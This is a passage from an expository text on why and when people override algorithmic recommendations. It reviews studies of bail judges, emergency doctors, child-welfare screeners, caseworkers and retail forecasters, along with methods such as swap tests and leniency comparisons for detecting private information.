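Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, could also cause the extra cost. People may compare their result with what the recommended action would have given them. If the doctor feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the threshold for testing falls to about 5% after advice to test and rises to about 18% after advice not to. Unlike blame, loss aversion would affect even decisions that nobody else sees.

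### Evidence from bail decisions

It is hard to tell whether people follow a recommendation because it informs them or because it protects them from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate these motives. Judges could already learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law also recommended release without money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

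If recommendations matter only for their information, this change should not have affected judges who already knew the risk levels. If recommendations reduce the blame for a release that goes wrong, judges should have become more lenient. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases. Information may explain part of this rise, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases and, after accounting for the remaining cases, that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

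These results fit the blame explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have felt obliged to do what the legislature wanted. The results also don't show that judges followed the recommendation too much. Before the change, judges may have been too harsh because they feared blame for releasing someone, and the recommendation may have corrected that bias.

Elections provide another test, because they change how closely the public watches judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. A lasting misunderstanding of the algorithm would not explain this temporary change.

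An algorithm protects people from blame only if others accept it as an excuse. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) tested how observers judge people who follow advice. When someone followed advice to act generously, observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI. But they did not punish people less when the adviser was human rather than an AI. Observers may react differently to a wrong diagnosis than to selfishness.

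### Overriding to look skilled

Reputation can also cause under-adherence. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who predicts which of two outcomes will happen. Half the workers are more accurate than the algorithm and half are less accurate. Each worker knows which kind they are, but their manager does not. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's prediction and eventually the outcome. Workers want the manager to think they are skilled.

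Predictions would be most accurate if skilled workers used their own judgement and the others copied the algorithm. But then overriding the algorithm would prove that a worker was skilled, even if the worker's prediction turned out wrong. Less skilled workers would therefore start overriding it too, until doing so no longer improved their reputation.

The first column below gives Weitzner's numerical example. The second solves the same equations for a much better algorithm.

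| | Weitzner's example | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of less skilled workers alone | 55% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | 60% | 75% |
| Accuracy of skilled workers alone | 62% | 80% |
| Share of disagreements in which less skilled workers override | 98.5% | 74% |
| Average accuracy of all workers with the algorithm | 58.5% | 70.1% |
| Average accuracy if less skilled workers always copied it | 61% | 77.5% |

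In both examples, workers with the algorithm are less accurate on average than the algorithm alone. In the first, they gain almost nothing from it, since their average accuracy is about 58.5% with or without it. The less skilled workers know that the algorithm is more likely to be right, so teaching them about its accuracy would not help.

The result holds only if some workers are better than the algorithm, since otherwise an override would not suggest skill. The manager must also see the algorithm's prediction, and workers' future pay must depend on how skilled they seem. Important decisions must be fairly rare, because a manager who sees hundreds of outcomes can soon tell who is skilled. Workers therefore have less scope to behave this way when they forecast weekly sales for every product in a shop than when they make one large investment decision a year.

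Both motives can affect the same person. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) combines them by giving separate payoffs for being right alone and wrong alone. If a person scores 1 for being right and −1 for being wrong, they should override the algorithm when it is less than 50% likely to be right. If being wrong alone scores −3 instead, they will override only when that probability is below one third. If being right alone scores 3 and being wrong alone scores −1, they will override whenever it is below two thirds.

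In this model, a slightly better algorithm can make final decisions less accurate, because someone who fears being wrong alone may use private information when the algorithm is mediocre but ignore that information once the algorithm improves.

### Changing who can see the choice

Almog (2025) tested the effect of visibility directly in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hiring 450 freelancers through Upwork to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, they first chose one of 16 categories, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would later score them, and the scores would affect who was offered more work at double the pay.

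For some workers, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew the specialist was supposed to score them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same AI-assisted task.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
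| Switched to the AI's answer, share of disagreements | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The visible group didn't become better at choosing when to switch. Almog found that randomly cancelling some of the hidden group's switches would have reduced its gains from the AI to almost exactly the visible group's level.

Reputation explains only part of the under-adherence. Anyone who always followed the AI would have been right about 85% of the time. Even the hidden group fell about 6 percentage points short of that, and visibility added another 2.7 points to the shortfall. Most of the shortfall must have had other causes, such as workers overrating their own answers.

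The workers' fear of looking bad was realistic. When Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, they penalized about three switches to the AI as much as one wrong answer, although they earned more by picking accurate partners. Some workers in the visible group had also heard that the specialist knew about their strong track records. This reassurance made no difference, and workers often said it had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

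People can use AI less to make a good impression even without a career incentive. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave 220 people the same kind of task and told half of them that a researcher would review their AI use on a short video call. Although their pay did not depend on the impression they made, they used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Removing bonuses or formal ratings may therefore not remove the motive.

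### When a prediction becomes a target

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in which predictions changed how hard caseworkers worked on different cases. Public employment agencies in the Swiss canton of Fribourg used an algorithm to predict how long each new job seeker would be unemployed, so that caseworkers could identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early.

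The study covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. Caseworkers first gave their own prediction for each job seeker, then saw the algorithm's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases. This let the researchers compare how the same caseworker treated similar people with and without it.

Caseworkers put more effort into the people who seemed to need it least. When the algorithm predicted 90 days of unemployment or less, caseworkers who saw the prediction were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. These job seekers also found work sooner, with no sign of lower pay or more frequent returns to unemployment. Caseworkers did not give more help to people who were predicted to be unemployed for a long time.

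When caseworkers did not see the algorithm's prediction, they did not hold more meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against cream-skimming, a common explanation for this sort of behaviour. In cream-skimming, staff concentrate on easy cases to improve their results.

Arni and Körtner suggest that the prediction became a target. If someone with a prediction of 60 days is still unemployed after 120, a supervisor may blame the caseworker. Suppose the caseworker expects this person to take 75 days without extra help. Cutting that by a fifth would meet the target, so another meeting seems worthwhile. If the caseworker expects 300 days, the target seems out of reach, and extra effort would do little to avoid blame. If the prediction is 200 days and the caseworker expects 75, the caseworker is under no pressure. This fits the finding that effort rose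 most when the algorithm and the caseworker both expected a short spell of unemployment.

The explanation is plausible but untested. It assumes that supervisors could see the predictions and used them to judge caseworkers, and the experiment did not vary either condition. Caseworkers might instead have taken a short prediction as a sign that a little encouragement would be enough. Of four measures of caseworker behaviour, only meetings clearly changed, so the result needs replication.

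Caseworkers had little reason to respond to the algorithm's predictions for the information alone. Those predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own explained 3.3%. A poor forecast can therefore change behaviour if people think others will judge them by it. That change in behaviour can also help the forecast come true. If extra meetings shorten unemployment for people who were predicted to find work quickly, the algorithm will look more accurate than it was.

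### Separating motive from misjudgement

The clearest way to separate misjudgement from concern about blame or reputation is to change what other people can see or whom they blame, while keeping the person's information the same. Only behaviour driven by blame or reputation should then change.

| Change | If the cause is misjudgement | If the cause is fear of blame | If the cause is a wish to look skilled |
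|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers cannot see the algorithm's recommendation | Little change | More overrides | Fewer overrides |
| Someone else answers for bad outcomes | Little change | More overrides | Little change, if choices still affect reputation |
| Reviewers judge the reasons recorded at the time, not the outcome | Little change, unless giving reasons makes people think harder | More overrides with good reasons | Fewer overrides without good reasons |

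Almog's experiments made the first of these changes but did not vary who was held responsible for errors. They also did not measure how much private information each worker had about each image, so they cannot show whether visibility discouraged good overrides as well as encouraging bad ones.

Another check is to ask people what they believe separately from what they decide. Suppose 8% of similar patients have a disease. If a doctor anonymously estimates a patient's chance at 8% but still orders the test, the problem is the doctor's incentives. If the doctor estimates 15%, the problem is the doctor's judgement. Paying for accurate answers helps, but the answers must also be anonymous, since people may adjust the beliefs they report, as well as their decisions, to protect their reputation.

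The earlier explanations are still needed even if blame and reputation also affect the choice. The radiologists who double counted the X-ray evidence were assessing past patients, so their answers could not harm anyone or lead to a malpractice claim. Fear of blame in a real clinic could add to that error.

A shop could test this by hiding the algorithm's forecast from the supervisor for a random half of products. The supervisor would see only the manager's final forecast for those products, and the manager would know in advance which ones they were. The manager would also note which products they had private information about. If hiding the algorithm's forecast leads to more overrides where the manager has valuable information, fear of blame was probably suppressing them. If it leads to fewer overrides where the manager has no private information, the manager was probably overriding to look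 skilled. The supervisor must count overrides separately for products with and without private information, because the changes could cancel out in the total.

If the manager's choice stays the same in private, the likely cause is misjudgement, although loss aversion could also explain it. The manager may also not have believed the supervisor's promise not to look. Weitzner warns that firms may be tempted to break such promises, because comparing workers' forecasts with the algorithm's can reveal which workers are skilled.

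## Testing whether overrides contain private information

The checks so far have mostly relied on people to report when they know something the algorithm does not. They can be wrong, because a hunch can feel like knowledge. With good records, a supervisor can test whether taking overrides into account improves on the best prediction anyone could make from the algorithm's inputs alone. The main obstacle is that records often leave out the outcomes that matter most.

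### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. This is an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which a person's decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome that an algorithm learns to predict (the "label", in machine learning). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem goes well beyond criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

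Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 800. Both would release the same 700 people, of whom 70 later miss court. The judge also releases 100 people whom the algorithm would have jailed, and 20 of them miss court. So 90 of the judge's 800 miss court, or 11.25%. The algorithm would have released a different 100 people, but the judge jailed them, so we can't observe whether they would have missed court.

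A simple comparison uses only the outcomes on record. The records cover 700 of the people the algorithm would have released, and 10% of those 700 missed court. The algorithm therefore seems to do better than the judge, whose rate was 11.25%. But the judge may have had good reasons for jailing the other 100 people the algorithm would have released.

| Jailed defendants who would have missed court | Algorithm's true rate | Judge's rate | Who did better |
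|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 11.25% | Algorithm |
| 20 of 100 | 11.25% | 11.25% | Neither |
| 40 of 100 | 13.75% | 11.25% | Judge |

The records look the same in all three rows, so the simple comparison favours the algorithm even when the judge's overrides are excellent.

A common fix is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded inputs. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates under this kind of assumption, but only a range of possible answers when the judge may have seen information outside the records. The assumption can't be used to test whether overrides contain private information, because it amounts to assuming that the judge had none.

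Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes based on the decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that assumed bad outcomes for cases that several decision-makers consistently rejected. That may help to train an algorithm, but it would make a test of overrides circular, since it assumes that the experts were right.

Missing outcomes can also distort the algorithm. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that an algorithm trained only on released defendants estimates how likely people are to miss court *given that a judge chose to release them*. Suppose judges usually jail defendants who seem confused about their court date, and the records do not mention confusion. The algorithm will then underestimate the risk of releasing such people.

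Shops mostly avoid the problem of missing outcomes, except when a product sells out.

### Swapping predictions between matched cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for settings where outcomes are available whatever the person decided. If a person can tell apart cases that look identical to the algorithm, more often than chance would allow, the person must be using something beyond its inputs. The test works as follows:

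1. For each past case, collect the algorithm's inputs, the person's prediction and the outcome.
2. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so, using each case only once.
3. Calculate the total error of the person's predictions.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two predictions but leave the outcomes where they are. Then calculate the total error again.
5. Repeat the fourth step many times, and count how often the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones.

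The test starts from the assumption that the person adds nothing to the inputs. In symbols, if X is the inputs, Y the outcome and Ŷ the person's prediction:

Y is independent of Ŷ, given X

If the person has no private information, shuffling their predictions within pairs of matched cases should not make the predictions less accurate on average. If the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones in only 1% of repetitions, either the person has private information or an unlikely result has occurred by chance.

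Suppose two products have the same inputs and the algorithm predicts 100 sales for each. The manager leaves one forecast at 100 and raises the other to 140. The shop then sells 105 of the first and 150 of the second. The manager's squared errors are 25 and 100, a total of 125. Swapping the manager's two forecasts would raise the total to 3,725. One pair is weak evidence, but if swaps usually increase the error over hundreds of pairs, the manager's overrides contain private information.

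Both cases in a pair have the same inputs, so using those inputs better than the algorithm does would not improve the manager's result on the test.

### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied their test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for eight signs and test results, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, one of which is scored differently for men and women. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

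By this standard, the doctors did not do especially well. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would also have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

The doctors nevertheless passed the test. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine inputs. In most pairs, a swap changed nothing, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A swap would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a billion tries.

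The doctors may have known, for example, which patients were taking blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't account for them, and a patient's medical record may not list them.

Missing outcomes were less of a problem here than in bail decisions. The researchers could see whether patients came back after going home, and a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

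### What the swap test cannot show

A person can pass the swap test and still make predictions worse. Suppose the manager had raised the second forecast to 300 instead of 140. The total squared error would be 22,525, compared with 2,525 if both forecasts had stayed at 100. But swapping the manager's predictions would increase the error further, to 40,525. The manager was right about which product would sell more, so the test detects private information even though the override was far too large. The test therefore cannot measure whether people weigh their information correctly, the standard set out earlier for judging an override.

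The result also depends on which inputs the algorithm uses. The emergency doctors had information that a simple nine-input score did not use. Some of it may have been in the hospital's computer system, and a better algorithm could have used it. A hospital that wants to replace the score with such an algorithm would have to repeat the test with the new inputs.

Alur and colleagues also warn that their test ignores the possibility that a decision affects the outcome. In the emergency study, a patient in a hospital bed could get urgent treatment more easily than one at home. If specialists treated some borderline patients just because they were already in the hospital, the emergency doctors would have looked better at identifying who needed urgent treatment than they were.

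A negative result may just mean that there were too few useful pairs. In a test with only 100 pairs of patients, swaps changed the number of errors in just six, and the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. With 250 pairs, the evidence was already strong. Matching is also difficult when an algorithm uses hundreds of inputs, because few cases are alike. Researchers can match cases on the algorithm's prediction instead, but a person might then pass the test without private information, by using the same inputs better than the algorithm does.

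### Comparing judges who see similar defendants

The swap test does not work for bail decisions, because jailed defendants have no outcomes to compare. But if courts assign cases to judges at random, the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges can show what would have happened to people whom strict judges jailed.

The simplest way to use differences in leniency between decision-makers is a method called contraction, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* traces to research on bail from 2017. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The method starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the ten that the algorithm rates as riskiest. The remaining 80 can then be compared with the strict judge's 80. This method cannot evaluate the most lenient judge, and the group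 left after the removal still partly reflects that judge's choices.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed a more general method and applied it to 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention in each case. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Their 2023 working paper gives the details, and the published version reports the same main findings.

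Judges worked in shifts, so people arrested at about the same time had little control over which judge they faced. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how the algorithm would have performed alone:

1. They took all defendants below a certain risk score. For each judge, they calculated the share of these defendants released and the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested again, which they call misconduct.
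2. They drew a line through the 62 results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line estimates how often misconduct would occur if every defendant below that score went free, as the algorithm would recommend with that score as its cut-off.
3. They repeated this for different cut-offs, then compared each judge with the algorithm *at the same release rate*.

The last step separates poor predictions from a preference for leniency or strictness. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest, but wants to jail more people than it recommends, would do exactly as well as the algorithm at the same release rate. At a given release rate, a judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently.

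Random assignment greatly narrowed the possible range for the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm. Without it, the missing outcomes could be anything, and that share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though this figure is much less precise.

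Across the city as a whole, 15.9% of the people the judges released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these numbers imply that only about 9% of those they jailed would have committed misconduct if released. The margin of error on that estimate is wide, but there is no sign that the judges were jailing the riskiest people.

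The main finding held up when the researchers changed their assumptions. When they relied less on extending the line, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they gave more weight to serious crimes, the figure was 91%, so judges who seemed to do badly were not simply concentrating on preventing the worst offences. When they used a more sophisticated algorithm, 95% of judges did worse than it did.

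The finding that 10% of judges beat the algorithm is less certain. Its standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. But the differences between judges do seem real, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for chance.

The study does not show that 90% of judges lacked private information. They may have had it but overreacted to it, as in the lunch-box example. These judges also usually made their decisions from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges who spent longer with each defendant might have had more to add.

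### What the better judges seemed to know

To find out what made some judges better, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm ("low-skill") from the rest ("high-skill"). Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a supervisor could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides.

The groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained a program to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone, then estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the judges had always decided as predicted. The estimates were almost identical for the two groups. But high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while low-skill judges' were worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from information that isn't among the algorithm's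 inputs.

The written reports contained some of this information:

- Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk.
- They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, although these did predict misconduct.
- In a survey of 28 judges, low-skill judges put more weight on race. High-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug or alcohol problems, and what the defendant could afford to pay.

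Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard a case in which another person, free before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed. Such a case may have felt like useful experience to a low-skill judge, but it contained almost no information about the next defendant.

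Better predictions may not explain all of the high-skill judges' success. These judges more often required people to accept supervision, or treatment for drug or alcohol problems, as a condition of release. If these conditions prevented misconduct, some of the judges' apparent skill at predicting who was safe to release would have come from making those people safer. The survey and the patterns in the reports are also only suggestive, because they compare small groups of judges who may differ in other ways. For example, former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

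### When the decision is meant to change the outcome

This difficulty is greater with university advisers, whose job is to change what happens to students. Schechtman and colleagues adapted the swap test to this setting in their study of Georgia State University.

The university had randomly assigned 520 of 1,037 new students to specially trained advisers, who also had access to an algorithm's risk ratings. These students earned higher grades and were more likely to graduate than the other 517. That comparison shows the effect of the whole programme, but not how much the advisers' own knowledge contributed.

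The researchers therefore looked within the advised group. After removing incomplete records, they had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They paired students in the same semester who had similar characteristics when they enrolled, such as school grades and family finances. They swapped the advisers' actions within each pair, testing 20 kinds of action separately. They looked for links with bad results as well as good ones, because an adviser who spots a struggling student will often act shortly before that student gets low grades.

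Of the five kinds of action that passed, help with a degree plan was associated with high grades that semester, and recommending a schedule was associated with returning the next semester. The other three were associated with lower grades: correcting a student's schedule, warning about slow progress, and asking the student to make an appointment.

Some of the advisers' notes point to private information, such as a medical condition that led one adviser to arrange a student's classes close together. But the notes suggest another explanation for the link between schedules and returning. Students who ask what to take next semester probably already intend to come back, whatever the adviser recommends.

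The estimate that two in three interventions drew on outside context is therefore probably too high. It counts every instance of the five kinds of action, including schedule recommendations, which advisers routinely gave to most students. All five results were also only just statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing so many actions.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers did not have the algorithm's risk ratings and matched students on information from the time of enrolment. An adviser who looked up last semester's grades could have passed the test, even though an algorithm could easily have used those grades too.

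Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of inputs, actions and outcomes alone can never establish whether overrides contain private information, because identical records can arise whether or not advisers choose the right students to help. The notes are therefore valuable, since they show what the adviser was responding to.

### When a fault changes the score

Another way to test overrides is to see what people do when the algorithm makes a known mistake. Deliberately giving wrong advice about real children would be unethical, but a technical fault once caused an algorithm to give it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how people responded.

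Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, an algorithm gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers still made the decision, but they needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk reports uninvestigated. The county later discovered that its system had been feeding the algorithm some wrong values, often zeros. Researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports, including those from before the algorithm was introduced.

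Most scores were right or nearly right, but workers seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations into reports with scores that were too low seem to have been worthwhile, since social workers opened a case after more than half of them, compared with 15% of investigations into the others.

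Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Investigation rates clearly differed only among the highest displayed scores, where workers investigated 66% of all reports that the system marked as needing a supervisor's approval to ignore and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

These overrides show that the workers had information the faulty score lacked, but not that a working algorithm would also have lacked it. The workers could look up the correct records in the county's database, so some of them may have read the values that the algorithm should have received, which were private only because of the fault. The workers had also learned to assess reports before they had the algorithm, and new staff who had always worked with a score might have been slower to question it.

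The comparison has two further weaknesses. Some recalculated scores differed from the originals because the facts of a case had changed, for example when investigators identified a different suspect, so the "correct" score could reflect information nobody had at the time of the call. And when the hotline worker decided not to investigate, the researchers couldn't see whether social workers would have opened a case, which is the selective labels problem again.

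### Which checks to run, and in what order

A supervisor should start with the missing outcomes, because they determine which of the other checks will work.

| Check | Data needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Are outcomes available whichever way the person decides? | All cases, including those the person rejected, with decisions and outcomes |
| 2. Does swapping predictions between matched cases make them worse? | The algorithm's inputs, the person's final predictions and complete outcomes |
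| 3. Are decisions with overrides better than the algorithm's alone? | The algorithm's recommendations as well; if outcomes are missing, also who decided each case, and near-random assignment to several people |
| 4. What did the people who made good overrides know? | Reasons written down before the outcome |

If many outcomes are missing, the supervisor should skip the second check and use the third, which relies on differences in leniency. If cases do not reach people roughly at random, the supervisor may have to start assigning them that way or accept a wide range of possible answers.

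The second and third checks are most useful together. If swaps make predictions worse but overrides still do more harm than good, people have private information and are using it badly, perhaps by making adjustments that are too large. If swaps make no difference despite plenty of informative pairs, and overrides do harm, people are probably adding noise. If the final decisions beat the algorithm but swaps make no difference, people may be correcting how the algorithm uses its inputs, which a better algorithm could do.

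For numerical forecasts, the supervisor can also compare the size of each override with the forecast's error, as described earlier. A later section covers what companies found when they examined overrides in retail, forecasting and hiring.

Ranking individuals with these checks takes a lot of data. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, and Angelova and colleagues still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A shop with a few dozen overrides per manager should first pool its managers' records, and check individuals only once it has many more overrides for each.

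The supervisor should also save the inputs and the recommendation exactly as they stood when the person made the decision. Georgia State's old risk ratings were unavailable to researchers, and nobody could reproduce the fault in the county hotline's tool to see what scores the faulty tool would have given earlier calls.

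## Deciding where businesses should allow overrides

A company can let staff override an algorithm for some predictions and not others. For example, it could allow overrides for new products but not for old ones, or let staff lower a forecast but not raise it. In company records, the same staff improve some predictions and make others worse, which suggests that such distinctions matter. It is less clear whether private information explains the difference.

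### Raising and lowering a forecast

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes the companies in more detail. Three manufacturers of medicines, food and household products made monthly forecasts, and a retailer made weekly ones. The records covered 1,536 products.

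At each company, a program made a first forecast from past sales. Staff from departments such as marketing and production then met to decide whether to change it. The most common reason for a change was a planned promotion. The food company changed 92% of its forecasts, and the retailer changed about 10%.

The changes improved accuracy on average at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer. At all four companies, lowering a forecast worked better than raising it. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual sales. The last column shows the error from assuming sales would be the same as in the previous month or week.

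| Forecasts that staff changed | Program's forecast | After the change | Repeating the last period's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

Averaging percentage errors makes raised forecasts look worse. A forecast can be 300% too high but never more than 100% too low, so a few large increases that go wrong can dominate the average. The median is less sensitive to them. Raising forecasts cut the manufacturers' median error slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but doubled the retailer's, from 21.2% to 43.2%.

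Staff were more often right about the direction when they made larger changes. When the manufacturers raised a forecast by less than the typical amount, sales exceeded the program's forecast 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger increases. At the retailer, the figures were 36% and 61%. Decreases were in the right direction between 63% and 82% of the time, depending on their size and the type of company.

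Fildes and colleagues used data they had held back to test a ban on small changes, which these figures seem to support. Blocking the smaller half of the changes did little for the retailer's raised forecasts and made lowered forecasts less accurate at both types of company. The ban still allowed large increases, which did the most damage, and it blocked many small decreases that were worth making. Halving every change reduced the error on the retailer's raised forecasts from 47.7% to 38.5%, but increased the error on the manufacturers' lowered forecasts from 29.8% to 49.3%. A rule that treats increases and decreases alike therefore gives up some of the benefit.

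The same difference appears with a more modern algorithm. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied 30 million AI forecasts at a large European retailer, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners' large increases to the forecasts were common but often inaccurate, while their large decreases were rarer and generally more accurate. On average, their changes did not improve accuracy. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where the study originated, reports that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and only half of their changes helped.

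Price, freshness and discounts strongly influenced which forecasts the planners changed. For example, they were more likely to change the forecast for a very expensive product. But this alone doesn't justify allowing overrides for expensive products, since planners may watch a product closely without knowing anything useful about it.

What the planners knew seems to be a better guide to where to allow overrides. Hoberg told KLU that when planners know about something the system can't take into account, such as a local event or a competitor's actions, their chance of improving the forecast can exceed 70%. But they tended to double count weather and discounts, which the system had already included. Discounts were therefore public information at this retailer, whereas a planned promotion was private information at the four companies in the earlier study because their programs used only past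 sales. A company needs to review its list of good reasons for overrides whenever it gives the algorithm new data.

### Products whose sales are still growing

A business can't tell from its records alone what its profits would have been without overrides. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied this with an experiment at a car-parts retailer. A program recommended removing certain products from stores, and the company's merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the program in a randomly chosen 15% or so of the stores and followed the merchants in the rest. The researchers could therefore compare the two decisions for the same product at the same time.

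The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average. They increased profit for products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, but reduced it for mature and declining products.

Overrides had a better overall result in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied 17,476 products and 24 merchants. An algorithm forecast demand and set the stock for every product, but for some products merchants could change the forecast before the algorithm used it. Letting them do this increased profit by 4.92%.

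Neither experiment directly compared adjusting an algorithm's inputs with overriding its final decisions, so the results don't show that people should adjust the inputs instead. The experiments also involved different tasks, since merchants in the first experiment were deciding whether to keep products that the program had selected for removal.

In both experiments, overrides improved predictions for growing products. In the second, the algorithm alone had an average squared error of 5.98 for growing products and 2.26 for established ones. The merchants' changes reduced the error for growing products to 2.35 but made almost no difference for established ones, where it was 2.25. Growing products were only 3% of the total, so an average over all products would have hidden most of this gain.

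The benefit of overrides also depended on how much money a product made. Kesavan and colleagues sorted products into ten equal groups by their gross margin in the previous year. Overrides increased profit in the top three groups, had no clear effect in four, and reduced profit in the other three, although the evidence for one of those was weak. The gains in the top three groups equaled 107% of the overall gain because losses in other groups offset part of them.

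The larger sums of money at stake on high-margin products are only part of the explanation. Overrides also made forecasts more accurate for the high-margin half of products, but there was no sign of this for the low-margin half. Merchants overrode nearly the same share of established products in both halves, 82% and 79%, but they may have looked harder for information when a product mattered more.

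The latest experiment tested whether staff can pick the right products to override themselves. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, studied 553 workers who restocked smart vending machines in China. Some workers could not override the algorithm's restocking decisions, some could do so freely, and some could reduce the stock of at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut stock by 1.95%, but also cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit, stock fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall, because workers chose better products to override. The gains were again largest for growing products, and also for experienced workers and products with high incentives.

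### Exceptions to a hiring test

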